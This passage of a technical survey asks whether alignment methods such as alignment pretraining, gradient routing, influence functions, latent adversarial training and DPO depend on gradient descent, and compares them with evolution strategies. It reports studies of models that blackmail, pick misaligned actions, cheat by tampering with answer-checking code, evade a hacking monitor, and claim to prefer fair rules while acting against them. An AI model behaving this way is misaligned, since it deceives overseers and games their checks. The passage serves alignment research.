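The fall from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result because no synthetic document matched those scenarios. The 45% for ordinary data is harder to interpret because a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The figure could reflect no preference between the options as much as a bad influence from web text. The models also only chose between two written options and never had to act. Each pretraining run was expensive, so the team trained each version only once.

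The benefit persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Adding the documents late also worked. With 500 million tokens of them added during the last 1% of pretraining, the misaligned action rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout pretraining. The versions trained on aligned documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across general benchmarks.

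Results were less encouraging with a larger model. OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. This training took place after pretraining, in a stage called midtraining, and was followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. The aligned documents still helped on the multiple-choice scenarios, though less than in the original study. On agentic tests, they made no significant difference on average. In chat tests, documents about misaligned AI generally helped about as much as documents about aligned AI, so the benefit may come from making the subject more prominent to the model.

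Kutasov and colleagues found a more durable effect with other documents. Training on text about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's included no safety training. The two results are compatible if the effect of such documents lasts when later training reinforces it and fades when later training rewards other things.

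Documents can also change what a model learns from later demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on different documents and then fine-tuned them identically, and they ended up with different values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is, using models that assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, a model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90% of the time.

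The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still describe the rules and claimed to prefer them, so a developer who checked it only by talking to it would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised examples with GRPO, using another model. Under supervised fine-tuning, reading the charter had increased charter-following by 34% relative to a control model. Under GRPO without written reasoning, the increase was only 8%. When the team allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then made the profitable choice anyway.

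Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both use gradients, so switching from one to the other doesn't cleanly replace the optimizer. GRPO also changed the objective, from imitating given answers to earning reward for the model's own answers. An evolution strategy also rewards the model's own answers, so it might weaken the effect of the documents too. Most conditions in the study had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

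Reusing the documents with a new learner is easier than reproducing their effect. For example, a very simple language model might only count which word tends to follow each group of three words. Training it on every document about honest AI would make their phrases more probable, but would not help it with a dilemma described in unfamiliar words. Tice and colleagues' models did improve on unfamiliar dilemmas, which depended on how their networks generalise as well as on the data. Whether a network trained by random search would generalise in the same way is an open question. The team released its models, so a researcher could at least apply GRPO and an evolution strategy to each of them and check whether the documents' benefit survives equally well under both.

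### The reward model's own dependence on gradients

When a developer replaces GRPO with an evolution strategy and keeps the reward model, the chatbot's last stage of training no longer uses gradients, but it still depends on a reward model trained by gradient descent. Developers normally build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained with backpropagation and training it on preference comparisons, also with backpropagation. If an AI judge supplied the comparisons, the judge was trained by gradient descent too.

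This matters little if the reward model needs no further training, because scoring a reply requires only a forward pass. But it may need more training because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, an optimized chatbot can change which comparisons people face in future. Christiano and colleagues kept training their reward model on the robot's latest behaviour, and they report that this stopped the robot from exploiting the model's weaknesses. A developer who does the same needs a way to retrain the reward model during the run, even if the chatbot itself learns by random search.

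One way to avoid gradients is to use a scorer that needs no training. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't recognise most of what people want from a chatbot. People can recognise it, but they are slow. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who judged two-second clips, took roughly four seconds per judgement. At that pace, one person would need almost 2,000 hours to produce the 1,764,000 scores in Korotyshova and colleagues' instruction-following search, and reading a whole reply takes longer than watching a two-second clip.

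Bradley-Terry scores are easy to fit without gradients when there are only a few items to compare. A standard method first gives every item a strength of 1, then repeatedly updates the strengths. For each of an item's comparisons, it divides 1 by the sum of the two items' current strengths. It adds up the results and divides the item's number of wins by that total to get the new strength. If A beat B in three comparisons out of four, the total for each is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The new strengths are 3/2 and 1/2, so A has a 75% chance of beating B, which is the best fit. The method works for chess players, who meet repeatedly, but it can't score a chatbot's new replies because they have never appeared in a comparison.

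To score new replies, a model needs features that old and new replies share. According to Christiano and colleagues, some earlier researchers assumed that reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and others fitted a simple reward function by Bayesian inference. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) uses trees, which assign a reward by sorting behaviour through a series of tests. A tree for chatbot replies might test whether a reply contains an apology and whether it exceeds 300 words. Anyone could read and check such a tree, but if it rewarded apologies, a search could raise the reward by adding one to every reply.

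A neural scorer can do better, and random search could train one because it needs only the value of the Bradley-Terry loss. The easiest version would keep a pretrained language model fixed and adjust only the extra layer that produces the score. This layer may have a few thousand weights, about as many numbers as Korotyshova and colleagues' search adjusted. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so backpropagation and random search would produce the same scorer if both ran long enough. The choice of optimizer would then not affect the scores, even for replies unlike any in the training set.

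The fixed language model would still come from gradient descent, and it supplies the features that let the scorer handle new replies. Replacing it would mean pretraining a language model without gradients, and pretraining is the step that depends most on them in practice. If the developer instead adjusts the whole network, the loss no longer has a single minimum, and two scorers that fit the comparisons equally well may disagree on other replies. A researcher could measure this disagreement by training one reward model with backpropagation and another with random search on the same comparisons, and having both score replies from a chatbot that neither had seen.

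## Methods that need gradients

Some alignment methods need derivatives of the network as well as the value of a loss. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training document contributed to a model's behaviour, take derivatives of a finished network. They work on any network that backpropagation can differentiate, even if an evolution strategy tuned it. Gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain documents to a removable part of the network, changes the gradients during training, so it requires a learner that uses gradients.

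### Confining what a network learns

The gradient for a batch is the sum of the examples' gradients. Gradient routing sets some entries of an example's gradient to zero before adding it to the others, so the example can't change the corresponding parameters.

For example, a developer might train a network with two parameters, a and b, and want b to hold everything dangerous the network learns. A harmless document gives a slope of −2 for each parameter, and a dangerous document gives −6 for each. Ordinary training would add the two slopes for each parameter and move both parameters in proportion to 8. Routing deletes the dangerous document's slope for a, so a moves in proportion to 2 and b in proportion to 8. After training, the developer sets b to zero.

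Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* and tried it on several small problems. In one, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. They let images of 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild images of 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

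Their largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and confined learning from them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two virology examples. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on web text, so the lasting damage was mostly to virology.

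The virology loss stayed high even when the team left the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation. Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related text *absorption*. Once some units are good at predicting virology terms, they also help predict unlabeled virology text. The errors on that text shrink, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing over deleting the dangerous documents, because a developer never finds all of them.

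*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works when labels are missing. In its version, documents labeled as dangerous update only a reserved part of the network. Documents labeled as harmless pass through the network with the reserved part switched off, which trains the rest to work without it. Unlabeled documents update everything. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the removal, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount.

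They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. To test whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. This took 350 steps, the same number as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took only 50 steps for a model whose biology knowledge had been removed after training by a conventional method. Masking needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the experiments measured loss, not dangerous capabilities.

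Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method to several subjects. They gave each layer a small extra module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the rest of the network half the time. A developer could then switch modules on for some users and off for others. One such model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as five models trained on differently filtered data, and used a fifth of the compute.

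Roland and colleagues measured how much of a removed subject remained by calculating what fraction of an ordinary training run would reach the same loss. When they labeled only half of the training data, the fraction was 0.60 with masking and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, masking did as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. The researchers don't know whether later training, such as RLHF, would preserve the separation.

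Masking has also failed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used it to confine text that a model saw repeatedly to certain neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even with all its neurons in place, and removing those neurons made it worse still. The experiment also barred all other text from those neurons during training, whereas Shilov and colleagues let most of their text update the whole network. This stricter separation may have caused the poor performance.

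### Routing in reinforcement learning

Routing can also help with reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its developers didn't want. A monitor for hacking will miss some of it, and if the developer reduces the reward for flagged replies, the model may switch to the kinds of hacking the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to choose which parameters learn from each reply. They add two small adapters to a frozen model. Unflagged replies update both adapters, while flagged replies update only one, which the researchers delete after training.

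They tested this with GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the code that checked its answers. The monitor recognised only the crudest form of cheating. When the team penalised flagged replies, the model stopped cheating that way but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. With routing, it hardly cheated once the team deleted the disposable adapter. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When every reply updated both adapters and the team then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result.

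The team chose puzzles and a monitor for which penalties were known to backfire, so the experiment doesn't show how often routing would help in practice. Routing fails if the model starts to cheat on every attempt, because no honest solutions are left to learn from. It also needs a monitor or labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries to do without them and reports that this works, but not in realistic settings.

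Even switching from one gradient optimizer to another can interfere with routing. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If masking halves all the gradients that reach a parameter, Adam also halves the divisor, and the step stays the same size. Ward and colleagues therefore had to modify Adam to estimate the size from the unmasked gradients.

### Routing with scores alone

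An evolution strategy has no gradient to mask. In the tiny network, suppose a and b are each 0.1 higher in one altered copy. The slopes add up to −8 for each parameter, so the total loss falls by 1.6. We can't tell from this number how much of the fall came from the dangerous document or how much came from changing b. Ward and colleagues explain that their batch loss is a sum of separate terms, one per reply, and that this "is what makes routing possible".

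A developer could avoid this by keeping two scores for each copy, one for each document. In the example, the harmless document's loss fell by 0.4 and the dangerous document's by 1.2. The search could use only the harmless document's score to update a, and the sum of both scores to update b. Averaged over many independent random changes to a and b, this gives a slope of −2 for a and −8 for b, as the mask does. But half of the 0.4 came from changing b, which makes each estimate of a's slope noisier.

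Another option is to train the main network on harmless text, freeze it, and then train a small module on each dangerous subject. Each step can use any optimizer. Roland and colleagues tested this with backpropagation, and with complete labels it worked about as well as masking. When they labeled only half the data, the measure of remaining knowledge was 0.85, no better than with filtering, because the main network had already learned from the unlabeled dangerous text.

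Absorption is the hardest part of gradient routing to replace. Cloud and colleagues explain it only in terms of prediction errors, which an evolution strategy also reduces, so it might also occur with an evolution strategy that gives each copy of the model two scores. All experiments so far have used backpropagation. Ward and colleagues' version would be the easiest to test without it, since it trains only small adapters on a model that can already do the task. The versions by Shilov's and Roland's teams start from random weights, where random search is still impractical.

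### Tracing behaviour back to training data

The direct way to find the documents that led a model to give dangerous advice is to retrain it without each training document in turn and compare the results. For a million documents, this would take a million training runs. Influence functions use one trained model to estimate the effect of removing each document.

The estimate assumes that training reached a minimum of the average loss over n examples. At a minimum, the examples' gradients add up to zero. Removing example i upsets this balance, and the parameters move to a new minimum. The distance depends on curvature, because the same push moves the parameters further along a shallow valley than up a steep wall. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, then

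change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

where H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, plays the part of dividing by the curvature. Let f be the model's loss on a dangerous answer. Then

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The result is large and positive when the document's gradient, adjusted for curvature, points the same way as the gradient of f. In that case, removing the document would make the model much less likely to give the dangerous answer.

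Suppose a model has one parameter and its loss on each example is half the squared distance to a data point. With the data points 1, 2 and 6, the minimum is their average, 3, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will change the parameter by (3 − 6)/3 = −1, to 2. The correct answer is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. With a thousand data points, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

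Language models don't satisfy the assumption. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that developers rarely train networks to convergence, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

Researchers therefore approximate it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, relies on EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller tables. A small constant added to the curvature, known as damping, avoids dividing by zero. With these changes, the formula now estimates roughly how the model would change if it trained a little longer with less weight on the document, while a penalty kept it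 close to its current outputs and weights.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights around the trained model and measuring how closely the document's loss and f rise and fall together. The paper reports that this method matches the best classical influence functions and scales to billions of parameters. But the sampler follows gradients, with noise added. A sampler that used only loss values would also give the right answer eventually, but it would explore billions of dimensions far more slowly.

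A researcher could apply any of these calculations to a chatbot tuned by an evolution strategy, but the results might not be accurate. The formula predicts how a minimum of the stated loss would move, whereas an evolution strategy follows a reward averaged over nearby weights and usually stops early. Gradient training also stops early, so the formula is only a rough guide there too. A researcher could check the formula by removing the documents with the highest estimates, repeating the evolution-strategy run, and measuring the change.

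If the model were not differentiable, the developer would have to remove data and retrain, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. This is practical for a few large groups of documents, but not for finding one harmful document among millions.

### Adversarial training on internal activations

Safety training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing its ability to answer them, and attackers look for prompts that bring the answers out. Latent adversarial training tries to stop such prompts from working. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, to push the model towards the harmful answer, then trains the weights so that it gives the safe answer anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so this training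 may have more lasting effects than training on adversarial prompts.

The objective has two parts. Let δ be the change to the activations and θ the weights. The attack chooses δ, within a size limit, to maximize

loss on the safe answer − loss on the harmful answer

and training then chooses θ to minimize the same quantity. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up. It changes the activations at four depths in the network, with a size limit of 6, and takes 16 gradient steps to find each attack. Adam, in a variant called AdamW, then updates a small adapter.

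This objective contains no derivatives. The update to the weights needs only a score for how well the model resists attack, which an evolution strategy could use. Finding the attack is harder without gradients. If the activation at one position in the text has 4,096 numbers, one backward pass gives the slope for all of them. Two-sided differences would need 4,096 pairs of forward passes to get the same information at each of the 16 steps.

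Random noise takes less compute than a perturbation found with gradients, but it is a much weaker attack. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the gradient, so noise of size 6 raises the loss about as much as a change of size 0.09 along the gradient. Training on random noise therefore prepares a model for typical disturbances rather than the worst one, which an attacker would look for. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random vectors to selected hidden layers, trains the model for 20 steps to keep giving its original answers, and then blends the weights with those of the original model.

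A developer could also use gradients for the attack and an evolution strategy for the weights. But an attack designed for one altered copy of the model may not work on another. If each of 30 copies needs its own 16-step attack, each prompt would require 480 backward passes per update, which would cancel most of the savings from avoiding backpropagation.

Recent work has tried to reduce the data and computation the method needs while keeping its gradients. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), the usual version needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. The paper reports similar robustness from training on character traits, with about a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) searches for attacks on a smaller stand-in for the model that keeps only the most important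 neurons. A smaller network would also reduce the computation needed for a search without gradients, although this version uses gradients to choose the neurons. The paper tested only classifiers, not chatbots that write free text.

### DPO as a borderline case

Random search can minimize the DPO loss because the loss contains only probabilities. For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂,

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

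Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the loss by taking the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solving it for the reward R. This gives β × ln(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels.

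Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a probability of 10% and the rejected reply 5%, and β is 0.5. At the start of training the two ratios are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 12% and 3%, the loss falls to 0.53. If it changes them to 6% and 1.5%, the loss is also 0.53, although the preferred reply has become less likely.

Preferred and rejected replies often become more or less likely together. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the cause *gradient entanglement*. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the weights in the direction g₁ − g₂. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to

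preferred reply: g₁·g₁ − g₁·g₂

rejected reply: g₁·g₂ − g₂·g₂

If the replies are similar, g₁·g₂ can be larger than g₁·g₁, and then the preferred reply becomes less likely. For example, if there are two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (2, 1), the step is in the direction (−1, −1). This changes the preferred reply's log-probability by −1 and the rejected reply's by −3. Both fall, but the gap widens by 2, so the loss decreases.

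Moving the weights by (1, −3) would also widen the gap by 2, by raising the preferred reply's log-probability by 1 and lowering the rejected reply's by 1. But this step is more than twice as long as (−1, −1). Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a given distance, which is (−1, −1). The loss allows either result, so the optimizer determines which one the developer gets.

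Replacing backpropagation with random search doesn't solve this, because a two-sided difference estimates the slope of the same loss, and its average step is also in the direction (−1, −1). The search needs a different criterion, such as Chen and colleagues' one-bit test, which requires the preferred reply to gain probability and the rejected reply to lose it. The direction (1, −3) passes this test, unlike (−1, −1). Only about 7% of random directions pass in the example, and fewer pass when the two gradients are more similar.

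Chen and colleagues apply their test to pairs whose replies have similar probabilities, and train on the other pairs with ordinary gradient methods. They report higher length-adjusted win rates, and changes in the replies' probabilities that are consistent with less entanglement. But they changed the criterion as well as the optimizer, so the improvement may have nothing to do with avoiding backpropagation. They also cite research that adds a term to the loss to support the preferred reply, and other research that got better results by removing pairs with very similar replies. Since changing the loss or the data can reduce the fault without replacing gradient descent, the fault lies mainly in the loss.

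*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* comes closer to replacing only the optimizer, because it keeps the DPO loss. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a standard dataset of helpful and harmless replies. A larger model judged the trained models' answers to 500 new prompts. MeZO, a simple random search based on two-sided differences, made the model worse. The MeZO-trained model won 25.8% of comparisons with the model before preference training and lost 37.4%.

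A guided search did better. It ran the preferred and rejected replies through the network, compared the activations, and then tried only weight changes related to the differences. The tuned model's answers won 34.6% of comparisons with the starting model's and lost 28.6%. Against answers from a model trained by DPO with backpropagation, they won 34.2% and lost 33.0%. For long texts, the guided search used 11 gigabytes of memory, while backpropagation used 27. The search needs no derivatives, but it needs access to activations, which a developer tuning another company's model wouldn't have.

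MeZO's training loss was similar to the guided search's, and slightly lower at some steps, yet its answers were worse. A developer who watched only the DPO loss would have missed the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether random search reduces entanglement, because it doesn't report separate probabilities for the preferred and rejected replies. It also covers only one small model. Because the judge scored helpfulness and harmlessness together, the results can't show whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

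### How the methods compare

| Method | Dependent by definition? | Dependent in practice? | Dependent for its evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Yes, because the mask acts on gradients during training | Yes for pretraining; unknown for small adapters trained with separate scores | Yes, because every experiment used backpropagation |
| Influence functions | Yes, but only on derivatives of the finished network | Yes, because retraining without each document costs too much | Largely, because the method's accuracy on models tuned by random search is unknown |
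| Latent adversarial training | No, because its objective needs only losses and access to activations | Yes for finding strong attacks; no for updating the weights | Yes, because gradients found the attacks and trained the weights |
| DPO | No, because its loss needs only probabilities | No at 1.5 billion parameters with guided search; unknown for larger models | Yes for safety, because the comparison covered only general answer quality |

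## Evolution strategies guided by a reward model

An evolution strategy (ES) needs only a score for the text an altered copy of the model writes, whereas the guided search in the DPO experiment needed pairs of replies and access to the model's activations. The score can come from any reward model or from a program that checks answers. Qiu and colleagues use one of the simplest versions of ES.

### One update, step by step

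At each step, their algorithm tests 30 altered copies of the model. It makes a copy by adding independent random noise to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.001. The copy then answers training prompts and receives a score. The algorithm normalizes the 30 scores in the same way that GRPO normalizes a group's rewards, so copies that did better than average end up with positive scores. It then multiplies each copy's noise by that copy's normalized score, averages the 30 results, and adds a small multiple of the average to the original weights:

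θ ← θ + α × average of (Z × ε)

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for a copy's noise before scaling by σ, Z for the copy's normalized score, and α for the learning rate.

*Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats the copies as particles scattered around the current model, each with a mass equal to its reward. (Adding a constant to every reward makes all the masses positive and doesn't change the update.) If there are enough copies to surround the model evenly, the update moves the model towards their centre of mass.

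The algorithm stores one random seed for each copy of the model and regenerates the noise from the seed when it needs it. Storing the noise itself for 30 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 210 billion numbers. The algorithm adds the noise to the model layer by layer, tests the altered model, and then subtracts the noise, so it never holds a second full set of weights. Machines that test different copies only have to exchange seeds and scores, whereas machines that share gradient training usually have to exchange gradients.

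Qiu and colleagues left out common refinements, such as testing each change together with its opposite, to show what the basic algorithm can do. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy raised a three-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of five gradient-based set-ups reached 43.8%. They tuned the gradient methods separately for each model but used the same settings for the evolution strategy throughout. A program scored the puzzles, so the experiment did not test learned rewards.

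### The gradient that an evolution strategy follows

Although the perturbations are random, the average update approximately follows the slope of the reward. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with reward R = −(θ − 3)², and θ is currently 0, where the slope is 6. Two copies with perturbations of +0.1 and −0.1 have rewards of −8.41 and −9.61, so the two-sided difference is 1.2/0.2 = 6, which matches the slope.

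Normalizing the scores keeps the direction of the slope but discards its size. The two scores become +1 and −1, as they would if every reward were ten times as large. This lets Qiu and colleagues use the same learning rate for tasks whose rewards have different scales.

The two copies recover the slope exactly because the reward is quadratic. For other rewards, the update follows the slope of a smoothed reward, which is the average reward of the altered copies:

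J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε)

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive its gradient with the same logarithm rule that gives the policy gradient. Let w = θ + σε be the weights of an altered copy, and let p(w) be the probability density of drawing those weights. Moving θ changes which weights the algorithm is likely to draw, but it doesn't change the reward that any particular weights earn. So

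∇J = average of R(w) × ∇log p(w)

For normal noise, log p(w) is a constant minus |w − θ|²/(2σ²). Its gradient with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Substituting gives

∇J = (1/σ) × average of R(θ + σε) × ε

Unlike in the policy gradient, the only log-probability here is that of the noise. Its gradient has a simple formula, so an evolution strategy can follow a gradient without differentiating the model. Without normalization, Qiu and colleagues' update estimates ∇J from 30 samples, with the factor 1/σ absorbed into the learning rate.

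The derivation doesn't require R to be smooth. Suppose the reward is 0 when θ is below 1 and 1 when it is above, and θ is 0.9. The reward's slope there is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would not move θ. With σ = 0.2, a copy crosses the jump if its noise exceeds half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. Increasing θ makes this more likely. The slope of the smoothed reward is the normal density at 0.5 divided by σ, or 0.352/0.2 ≈ 1.76.

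The size of the noise matters here. With σ = 0.02, the jump is five standard deviations away, so only about one copy in 3.5 million would cross it. In a population of 30, all the rewards would almost certainly be identical and provide no learning signal.

A language model's reward can jump as its weights change. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the most probable token the same at every position, so the reply and its reward stay the same. A larger change may replace one token and thereby alter the rest of the reply, which can make the reward jump. Averaging the reward over copies of the model with altered weights smooths out these jumps.

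### MeZO, CMA-ES and EGGROLL

Other derivative-free optimizers differ in how they choose the changes to test and how they combine the scores. Sarkar and colleagues describe MeZO, the simple random search from the DPO comparison, as an evolution strategy with a single direction and two evaluations per step. Galatolo and colleagues use the same two-sided estimate, and they use the direction of earlier updates to choose which changes to try next. They also update the reward model at the end of every iteration, because the chatbot's replies have changed by then.

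CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the distribution's centre towards the best ones. It also adjusts the distribution's width and shape, so if the best candidates tend to raise one parameter while lowering another, more candidates in the next round will do the same.

CMA-ES can need a lot of memory to store its covariance matrix. The matrix has about 1.6 million distinct entries for 1,800 parameters, which is easy to handle, but it would have more than 10¹⁹ for seven billion. Researchers using CMA-ES on a language model therefore have to choose a small set of numbers for it to adjust.

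EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced, keeps all the weights adjustable and reduces the memory and computation the noise requires. Ordinary noise for a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns consists of 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead draw one random column and one random row, 8,192 numbers in total, and multiply them to produce a table of the same size with rank one. The computer can apply the row and column directly to the layer's input, so it never has to store the full table. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this makes training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise. The final update is a weighted average of many such tables, so it can have a much higher rank than any single one.

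With this speed, Sarkar and colleagues could use populations of up to 1,048,576. They trained a recurrent language model from random weights, using only integer arithmetic and no backpropagation. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent. Random guessing would score 8 and good modern language models score below 1, so both models were weak. They also had different architectures. The experiment is still evidence that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, which experiments on fine-tuning could not have shown.

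*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives exactly how rank-one noise alters the average update. EGGROLL weights each change by its reward, as if the noise were normally distributed. Because it isn't, the average update differs from the gradient of the smoothed reward. For example, if the reward is cos(2a + b), where a and b are the top-left and bottom-right weights of a two-by-two layer, its gradient always lies along the direction (2, 1). Normal noise preserves that direction. With σ = 1, rank-one noise divides the first component by 1 + 2² and the second by 1 + 1², giving (0.4, 0.5), so the update changes b more than a even though the reward is more sensitive to a.

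Kaya and Hashemi combined several waves into a reward with a local maximum that is also a local maximum of the smoothed reward. On average, EGGROLL's updates still push the weights away from this maximum in one direction, but with rank-two noise the weights return to it. EGGROLL's average update may not be the gradient of any function, so it isn't strictly true that every evolution strategy climbs some smoothed reward.

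The effect seems small in practice. It disappears for quadratic rewards, and for small noise it shrinks in proportion to σ². In the wave example, reducing σ to 0.001 would change the two divisors to about 1.000004 and 1.000001. Kaya and Hashemi also perturbed small blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and averaged the results over 8,192 directions. The average update had a cosine similarity of 0.980 to 0.984 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means the same direction. However, each block had only 256 weights, so the total perturbation was much smaller than in a search over the whole model.

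### A mild test of independence

Replacing GRPO with an evolution strategy is a fairly mild test of whether an alignment method depends on gradient descent. The change removes backpropagation from the last stage of training, but the new optimizer still follows an estimated gradient. If the method keeps working, it doesn't need derivatives of the network, but it might still fail with an optimizer that makes large jumps, recombines unrelated models or writes programs.

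A serious objection to calling the test mild is that an evolution strategy follows the gradient only on average, and a population of 30 is a very small sample in a space with billions of dimensions. A formula from Kaya and Hashemi, which assumes that the reward changes linearly near the current weights, puts the squared length of the error in the estimated gradient at roughly the squared length of the gradient times the ratio of weights to directions. With seven billion weights and 30 directions, the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient, so almost all of each step is random movement.

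The search can still make progress if most random directions barely affect the reward, because the small useful parts of the steps add up while the random parts don't. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions, but leave the explanation to future work.

Random movement also makes the final weights very different from those GRPO produces. Hoy and colleagues trained two models on Countdown, each with both an evolution strategy and GRPO, and compared the total changes to the weights. The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 for one model and 0.00008 for the other. They had predicted a value of about this size by assuming that only around a hundred directions matter for the task.

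The smoothed gradient also may not closely match the ordinary one. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rewards, the two converge as a model grows if σ shrinks faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights. For seven billion weights, this bound is about 0.000012, but Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't set a threshold for any particular model, but it also doesn't establish that noise of this size is small enough.

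So the test changes the direction of learning only mildly, but it moves the weights more in other ways. This additional movement could affect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of earlier abilities to it. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment on concise answers, however, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and evolution strategies did not.

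### Training on learned preference rewards

Most of these experiments used rewards that a program could check. The main test with learned preference rewards is of ESSA, a method from Korotyshova and colleagues that applies CMA-ES to a chatbot after supervised fine-tuning.

ESSA starts from a low-rank adapter, a small module that adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights. Supervised fine-tuning first trains both matrices by backpropagation. ESSA then applies singular value decomposition to each matrix, rewriting it as a set of directions and a strength, called a singular value, for each direction. ESSA freezes the directions and adjusts only the strengths. For example, raising a strength from 2 to 3 makes the adapter respond 50% more strongly along that direction, and setting it to 0 removes that direction's effect.

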